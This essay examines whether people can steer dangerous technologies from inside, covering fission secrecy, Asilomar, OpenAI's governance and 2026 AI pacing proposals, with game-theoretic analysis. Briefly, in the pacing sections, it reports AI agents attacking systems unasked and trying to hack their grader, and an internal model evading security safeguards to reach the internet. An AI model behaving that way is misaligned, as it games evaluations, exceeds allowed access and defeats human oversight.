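People who join a technology's development in order to shape it have to ask whether they are helping to build what they oppose, a question protesters rarely face. The case for steering holds only if their work doesn't speed the technology up enough to cancel the good they do, and if they keep the goals they joined with. Physicists, biologists and AI researchers have all tried to steer from the inside, with very different results.

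### Keeping uranium quiet

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, who had foreseen the nuclear chain reaction, learned in New York that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. Szilard, who had no job at the time, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret*, both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

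By March, teams in Paris and New York had both found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Within weeks, Szilard and a few friends put together an agreement that physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and the friends brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

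The French refused to keep their results secret. Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees he had little reason to take seriously. A news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already published his team's discovery, so secrecy already seemed too late. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments.

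Szilard tried again in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how a reactor would work and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a finished thesis. When Fermi found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side and Fermi gave in. That June the physicist Gregory Breit used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled what American scientists published on the subject, without government involvement.

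German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption themselves later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution seems right, because the German project had other problems. Many of the country's best physicists had fled, and the government never spent as much on the project as the Americans spent on theirs.

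This history doesn't fit the advice to act early very well. Szilard's early attempt failed and his later one worked, mainly because by June 1940 the German army was overrunning France and physicists no longer thought secrecy absurd. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The proposer's position also mattered, and Weart suggests that the French might have taken the first proposal more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had sent it.

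### The letter and the Franck Report

On 19 October 1939 President Roosevelt answered Szilard and Einstein's letter about the danger of a German bomb, saying he had set up a committee to study uranium. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* treats this as the first decision that led to the bomb.

The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the letter changed much. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 the committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. The push to build one came from Britain, where another committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to make. Its emissary, Mark Oliphant, helped convince the American science administrator Vannevar Bush of this late that year. The British work grew out of a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, which Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, considers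 as important as Einstein's letter.

Frisch and Peierls were refugees too. So the bomb might have arrived at about the same time without Szilard's letter, but probably not if every physicist who feared a German bomb had kept quiet. Einstein later regretted signing the letter. According to Time, he said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would never have lifted a finger".

Germany surrendered in May 1945, removing the reason many scientists had given for building the bomb. On 11 June a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, asked the government not to use it on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. The committee argued that a surprise attack would make it very hard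 for the United States to persuade anyone to trust it in an agreement to ban such weapons. If no agreement was possible, they thought the government should delay even a demonstration, because other countries would start racing to build their own as soon as they knew the bomb worked.

The Franck Report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union took four. But the report came too late to matter. A government committee had already recommended on 1 June that the military use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). On 16 June a panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi and Lawrence, told the committee they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

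By then the project had cost nearly $2 billion. Franck and colleagues felt they had to answer the argument that Congress and the public would want a return on the money, a clear example of Hughes's momentum. They also admitted it might look strange for the scientists who had started the project to object to its result. Although they knew far more about the consequences than Szilard had in 1939, they had far less influence over what happened next.

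### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists paused much earlier in their technology's life. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists were alarmed, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could easily copy genes from other species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

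In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. They disagreed for most of three days. Then lawyers explained that laboratories could face lawsuits if a worker fell ill, which reportedly helped people make up their minds. Under the final statement, most work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outdoors. Scientists were asked not to do a few experiments at all. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the field, issued detailed rules along these lines in June 1976.

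The rules changed how biologists worked more than how fast the field moved. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its human insulin experiments to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a secure enough laboratory. Scientists working with the new company Genentech succeeded first, having built the insulin gene chemically, which the rules treated more leniently. By the end of 1982, patients were using insulin made by bacteria. Meanwhile nobody had found any harm from the new methods, and the NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1979. David Collingridge would presumably have approved, since people could correct these decisions easily. We can't say whether the rules prevented an accident, because the work turned out to be much less dangerous than Berg and others had feared.

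Berg had several advantages that Szilard lacked in 1939. The signatories led their field, a single funder could enforce what they agreed on, and no war was coming. No company had much at stake yet, since Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, a year after the Asilomar meeting. The pause was also short, and everyone at the meeting expected to go back to work.

Critics see that last fact as the problem. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained within months that scientists were making public policy in private. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar had reduced the question to laboratory safety, which biologists could claim to handle on their own. The criticism returned in February 2025, when about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary,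 this time with biological weapons on the programme. The 1975 meeting had paid little attention to who would own the technology, who would benefit from it, and whether some things were worth making at all.

The narrow agenda is probably why the 1975 meeting reached agreement in under four days. Discussing weapons might not have achieved much. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while it was secretly setting up a programme to use the same methods in weapons, and it was unlikely to let them discuss it. But the public was more capable of handling these questions than the organisers may have assumed. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. A panel of ordinary residents studied the experiments and let them go ahead with a few extra conditions, a decision similar to the scientists' own.

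### From an email to a company

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about developing AI. The email later came out in court, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good to him for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit, pay its staff like a start-up, and support all regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

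The email goes straight from the first premise of the case for steering, that nobody can stop AI, to building the technology. That premise justifies a second group racing to build AI only if the group would behave better than Google and keep doing so under pressure.

Altman planned for some restraint. According to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, published by OpenAI (2024), he told Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit the next month. By early 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. That July, its research chief, Ilya Sutskever, listed what it needed to build safe artificial general intelligence. The first item was having the best AI results every year, and another was "an overwhelming hardware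 advantage". Musk left the board in February 2018 after a fight over control, and in March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit that could pay investors a limited return.

Meanwhile, a charitable funder tried to buy influence at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board to help oversee safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the work it funded. It reasoned that if powerful AI arrived sooner than most people expected, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only studied the risks. That was a good forecast. Open Philanthropy also planned to ask later whether its involvement was "tangibly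 helping", but outsiders can't easily check the answer because board discussions are mostly private.

Some of OpenAI's staff decided they could steer AI better elsewhere. In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic. They argued that serious safety research needed the most advanced models, which meant building them. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took his place.

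### The board's decision and the staff's

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner and Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. If Toner had sided with Altman, the board would have split three to three, so the seat that Open Philanthropy had obtained gave her a decisive vote on his removal.

The decision lasted four days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed it too. Altman came back, and Toner, Sutskever and another director who had voted against him left the board. The directors had the legal right to choose who ran the company, but they couldn't make anyone work there, and if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued without a nonprofit overseeing it.

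Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust for the board's decision and found that worries about AI safety had not prompted it. The episode, often described as the failure of a safety brake, is therefore better evidence of whether the board could enforce a decision than of what it would have done with a dangerous model. The board also gave the staff very little explanation, and it might have kept more of them if it had laid out its reasons.

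OpenAI has since rebuilt its governance. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. As Stokel-Walker describes, an agreement with California's attorney general lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

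That is a stronger power than the 2023 board had on paper, but there are doubts about the people who would use it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, finds that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million. If halting a release cut the value of its holdings by 10%, the Foundation would lose about 400 times what it gave in grants that year.

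The courts haven't settled whether OpenAI was entitled to change in this way. Musk sued, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the original charitable purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an advisory jury found after two hours that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims.

### Did worrying about AI speed it up?

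Ben Landau-Taylor argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that people who feared AI did more than almost anyone to bring it about. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had donated to an institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI as a threat to humanity. Thiel met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, was a major donor to the same cause. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. The $30 million grant came after that. From 2015 to about 2022, the movement also invited AI companies to recruit at its conferences.

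Landau-Taylor adds that the result was predictable. He writes that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might inspire people to build what they were warning about. Both agreed that it might, and neither gave a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm. He now expects the same mistake with governments, because he thinks officials who become convinced that AI will decide the future will fund it, probably through the military, instead of regulating it to a halt.

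Who met whom is mostly undisputed. It is less clear what difference the introductions made, because we can't tell from them what would have happened otherwise. Thiel and Musk had the money and the interest to invest in AI anyway, and Google was already spending heavily on it. But the charge is hard to dismiss altogether, because Altman's email shows that one of the founders started from the belief that AI was coming regardless and used it as a reason to build.

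One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Landau-Taylor's essay replied that the movement was never a single actor with a single plan, and that as more people noticed what AI might do, they were bound to react in different and partly contradictory ways. This is a fair defence of individuals, since someone who opposed the grant in 2017 isn't responsible for it. But it is less help to a person deciding whether to raise the alarm, because they still have to consider how everyone who hears it will react.

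Landau-Taylor also doubts that slowing AI would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and would handle it no better in ten years. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* agrees with some of his criticism but not with this. It argues that if AI is dangerous, smaller disasters will probably come first, and slower development would leave more time to learn from them. If so, the charge that the movement sped up AI is more serious, because any years lost would have been useful.

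### Would someone else have done it?

The usual defence of taking part is that if an engineer turns down a job at an AI company, someone else will take it, so accepting speeds up development very little. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that an engineer's work would bring a dangerous technology forward by ten days, and that there is a 90% chance someone equally good would otherwise do it. Taking the job then brings the technology forward by only one day on average.

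Economics gives a way to estimate that chance. When one more person offers to work in an industry, pay falls slightly, so employers create some extra jobs and some other workers drop out. Total employment rises by d/(d + s), where d and s measure how strongly the number of jobs and the number of willing workers, respectively, respond to pay. If the two are equal, each person who joins adds half a worker. If there are plenty of willing applicants and s is three times d, each adds a quarter. If companies would hire nearly anyone good enough but few such people exist, d may be three times s, and each adds three quarters. So the defence works for an ordinary programmer but works badly for the best researchers, whom AI companies compete for and who are most likely to have any influence.

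It hardly applies to founders, who create a new position instead of filling an old one. OpenAI, for example, gave Google a competitor. Google had chatbots it hadn't released to the public, and when ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried their products out. OpenAI may have sped up the release of AI more than the underlying research, but releases brought in customers and investment, which paid for more research.

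Even if someone else would have taken the job, that shows only that joining does little harm. To do good, an insider has to make a choice that the replacement wouldn't have made. Suppose the engineer has a 2% chance of facing a decision worth 100 days of extra preparation, and would get it right when the replacement wouldn't. That is worth two days on average, more than the one day lost by speeding up the technology. If the chance is 0.5%, the average gain is only half a day, and joining does more harm than good. People who rely on this defence have to believe that a replacement would match their engineering but not their judgment. That's possible, but companies mostly hire people who agree with them.

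The same question applies to the acts in these three histories. The answers in the table are rough judgments, because nobody can rerun the events.

| Act | What would probably have happened otherwise | Speed added | Direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | The British findings reach Washington in 1941 anyway | Little | Little |
| Withholding the carbon result, 1940 | Fermi publishes it | None, and may have slowed Germany | Perhaps a lot |
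| The pause in genetic engineering, 1974 | Universities or legislators set rules later | None, with slight delay | Some, on laboratory safety |
| Founding OpenAI, 2015 | Google keeps a larger lead | Probably a good deal | Hard to tell |
| Open Philanthropy's grant, 2017 | OpenAI raises the money elsewhere | Some | Little that lasted |

The $30 million grant is the most disputed of these. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that expanding OpenAI's computing cluster would cost at most $17 million to $18 million over the following year, so $10 million a year was a lot of money for OpenAI. Defenders of the grant answer that OpenAI had other wealthy backers. Without it, they say, OpenAI would have raised its next round sooner and might even have become a commercial company earlier. That's plausible, but if money was so easy to find, OpenAI had less reason to listen to any one donor, which weakens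 the argument that the grant could buy lasting influence.

Reasoning from replaceability can also mislead a whole group. If any of ten physicists would have warned the government had the others not done so, each can truthfully say that their own silence would have changed nothing. But the government would have received no warning if all ten had stayed silent. Landau-Taylor criticizes a movement, so its members can't answer the criticism by pointing out that another member would have done the same.

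### How aims shift

In September 2017, during negotiations over the planned company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk and Altman, admitting that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had expected their shares to be valuable, so they hadn't objected when Musk asked for control, even though they thought it could make him a dictator. People rarely notice money influencing them this way, and they write about it even less often. OpenAI had been founded as a nonprofit less than two years earlier, and the money was still hypothetical.

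When the board removed Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's staff would soon have been able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and his removal put the sale at risk. Many of them surely also believed that the board had made a mistake, or were loyal to Altman and to each other. We can't separate these motives, and the employees may not have been able to either.

Loyalty can affect insiders' judgment even when no money is involved. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. It listed informal relationships between the two organisations as an advantage because they would make communication easier. They probably did, but such relationships, even when they are disclosed, also make it harder to conclude that friends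 are doing something dangerous.

An organisation's aims can shift even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose half of a company's 100 employees worry about what they are building. Each year 20% of the worried employees and 5% of the others leave, and 30% of all replacements are worried. After five years, only 27 of the 100 employees are worried. When employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic, their departure may have had some of this effect on OpenAI, and it also added another company to the race.

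The physicist Joseph Rotblat went to Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. He left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one, and is the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay he recalled why others had stayed. Most wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers. The first test still took place in July 1945, and Rotblat was in England when his former colleagues argued about what to do with the bomb.

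## Can those who steer from inside also slow things down?

Joseph Rotblat could leave the atomic bomb project but could not slow it. The people who run today's leading AI companies can at least slow their own work, and in 2026 some of them began to. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both argued earlier that nobody could stop AI, which is a premise of the case for steering it. If they can now affect its pace, that premise is no longer quite true of them.

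### From steering to pacing

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that people could steer AI but not stop it. In an essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recommended intervening "as surgically as possible", through voluntary steps by companies and rules that bind everyone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On The Adolescence of Technology*). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic had also said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI work.

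In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to "pace" AI, which means deliberately limiting how fast its capabilities advance without stopping development. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader that evaluated their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet.

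His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic agreed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument against pausing in 2023, but a weaker one against preparing to pause, because verification systems and international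 agreements take years to build, and people could have started on them before there was much to learn from the models.

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that people now need to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

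The claim that a pause is undesirable matters more to the argument than the separate claim that it is infeasible, because feasibility is irrelevant if a pause is undesirable. If a pause were desirable but infeasible, the obvious response would be to try to make it feasible. Amodei's promise to stop if he changed his mind also implies that Anthropic can stop its own work, so by "infeasible" he must be referring to what everyone else would do.

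### How much time does pacing buy?

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main reason, which was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

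Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its median estimates:

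- The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.
- Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about two and four weeks.
- The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

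These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty. The first also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. But it makes sense that the training delay would achieve so little, since Anthropic's researchers can keep working during it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that he should have said 85 rather than 50. He supposes that Anthropic will need six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days, and even that overstates the delay, because researchers can use the previous model while they wait.

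Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States slowed down alone for that long, it would probably lose its lead. It could try to widen the lead with export controls, or persuade China to slow down too.

Lifland thinks many years of slower development are necessary, far more than any American lead allows. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race anyway, the project wants the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback resembles Amodei's plan. The project and Amodei disagree mainly about how close anyone is to knowing how to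 make superintelligence safe.

### OpenAI's ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Their essay calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

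Unlike Anthropic's waiting period, which limits speed, OpenAI's proposal limits how far AI can advance. The reason for this limit is that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2015 Altman thought AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped, but he is now at least considering leaving part of it unbuilt.

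It's unclear how much the ceiling would restrict anyone. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but the ceiling rises with confidence in safety, so its effect depends on whose confidence counts. If the companies judge for themselves, they can raise it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

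OpenAI also delayed training, in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

### Whose interests does pacing serve?

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found Altman's worry about the speed of AI worthy of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, since Altman runs one of the companies responsible. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement". Amodei mentions that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

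Slowing down hasn't obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected a short delay to cost little, or thought that safer models would sell better, but we can't tell which from one morning's share price.

Some details of the proposals count against the charge of capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause by carelessness. A company writing rules for its own benefit would probably ask for the opposite. The waiting period also falls mainly on whoever is ahead. Still, rules that slow everyone can protect a leader's position, and Anthropic would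 have a lot of influence over a debate it started.

Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because recruits and customers value them. Amodei admits that this works better if Anthropic leads and that leading speeds up the whole field, but he says it also works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore encourage good practices without racing so hard to build superintelligence. Amodei answers that Anthropic's record, which includes giving up revenue and parts of its lead, supports the strategy. That record shows that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices, but not how fast the field would have moved without the company.

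Chinese critics could reasonably call pacing a Cold War tactic. Amodei asks for cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A Chinese official could read this as a request to accept second place permanently, which is how the Baruch Plan may have looked to the Soviet Union. Amodei could reply that America could not safely slow down without the controls. Both may be right, which is why a plan that combines safety cooperation with export controls is hard to negotiate.

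### Restraint alone and together

Joe Carlsmith analysed these problems in March 2026, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic but wrote on his own behalf. He distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together.

An actor working alone has two main options. It can "burn a lead", which means getting ahead and then using the extra time for safety, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. The extra time can't exceed the lead, and trying to get ahead can make everyone go faster. Dropping out doesn't remove the danger from the remaining racers, though a company that drops out can still publish safety research.

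Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about domestic regulation. Governments already require evidence of safety from airlines and nuclear plants, and he thinks a company that could kill everyone should have to persuade a neutral body before it proceeds. Agreements between countries are much harder, because nobody has the authority over countries that a government has over companies. He disagrees with people who want to drop technical safety research and work only for a ban. But he thinks a delay of even a few years would be valuable, and that a civilisation should at least "build the brakes" in case it needs them.

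In his view, the best kind of restraint would set safety standards for each new level of AI and let developers who meet them continue. It could also favour narrower or less autonomous systems. The choice between steering and resisting then largely disappears, since an agency that can hold back one kind of system and approve another is doing both.

### A race that neither side has to run

Carlsmith argues that, because of the stakes, the United States and China may not be in the prisoner's dilemma people often assume, in which both would be better off holding back but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose that if you build superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the future. If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and otherwise your rival shapes the future. If neither of you rushes, the chance falls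 to 10%, and the future is something in between.

Suppose a future shaped by your country is worth 100 points to you, one shaped by your rival 50, the one in between 75, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both countries race, each is equally likely to win. These values are invented, but the risks are Carlsmith's. The table shows each option's average value to you.

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival races |
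|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 67.5 | 20 |
| **You race** | 50 | 35 |

If your rival races, you should race too, because 35 is more than 20. But if your rival holds back, so should you, because winning alone adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If your rival sees things the same way, neither side will want to change course once both are holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others will help.

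Your best choice therefore depends on what you expect your rival to do. With these numbers, holding back is better if you think there is at least a 46% chance that your rival will too. If both sides put that chance at 30%, both race, but if both put it at 60%, both hold back. Believing that a race is inevitable can therefore cause one, even though neither government wants it.

Small changes to the values can restore the prisoner's dilemma. If a future shaped by your rival is worth less than about 11 points to you, racing is your better choice whatever your rival does. So the more Americans and Chinese see losing to the other as almost as bad as extinction, the harder restraint becomes. Racing would also be better against a rival who waits if holding back reduced the risk only to 35% instead of 10%, which is why Amodei's question about the use of extra time matters so much.

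The game can also be easier than a stag hunt. If racing side by side made both countries so careless that the risk of extinction rose to 80%, joining the race would be worth only 15 points to you, less than the 20 you would get by letting your rival race alone. Each side would then hold back whatever it expected the other to do. But Carlsmith warns that one side may not believe in the risk. Such a government will race regardless and see no reason to sign an agreement.

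Small delays therefore have a use that estimates of lost days leave out. If a rival can see that Anthropic has held back a model, it may think American companies are more likely to keep to an agreement. Amodei's embedded evaluators could also help, by letting outsiders check. But each time he calls a pause infeasible, he gives rivals a reason to expect that American companies would not keep to one, and a 14-day wait may be too short to outweigh that. The effect on governments could be small either way, because Chinese officials presumably care more about what the American government does than about one company's schedule.

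### What slowing down can cost

An international agreement could concentrate power dangerously. Inside one country, a regulator can halt or approve AI development without owning any AI, just as aviation regulators certify planes without building them. Rival countries have a harder time finding a neutral judge. To approve the next American model, inspectors might need to see the methods behind it, and the United States would worry that Chinese inspectors would pass them on. Carlsmith fears that this pushes countries towards one joint project, or towards a single power strong enough to impose its rules on the rest.

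Checking for secret research could also require frightening amounts of surveillance. Advanced chips are relatively easy to track because very few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Research into better algorithms is harder to track because it needs far less equipment. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so catching up could take from about 17 months to almost four years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, with fewer people and chips devoted to it, but AI that does research could speed it up again.

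A slowdown might cause democracies to lose ground to authoritarian countries, either because only the democracies slow down or because it gives everyone else time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this. Permanent rule by a dictatorship with superintelligent AI would also be a disaster, and he doesn't think anyone can show that it is too unlikely to matter.

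Progress can also build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ends. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years but let research continue. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the same chips can do eight times as much when the ban ends. Companies might then make two years of progress in a few months, and people would have less time to adapt than if nobody had paused. A waiting period has an advantage over a single halt here, because a limit that stays in force and loosens gradually would avoid some of this jump.

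### When is a delay worth it?

Even a perfectly run pause would postpone whatever good superintelligence could do. In 2002, Nick Bostrom wanted to delay dangerous technologies, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that long delays to AI could be bad for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would reduce their risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives them (1 − p) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 years as long as p is below about 97%.

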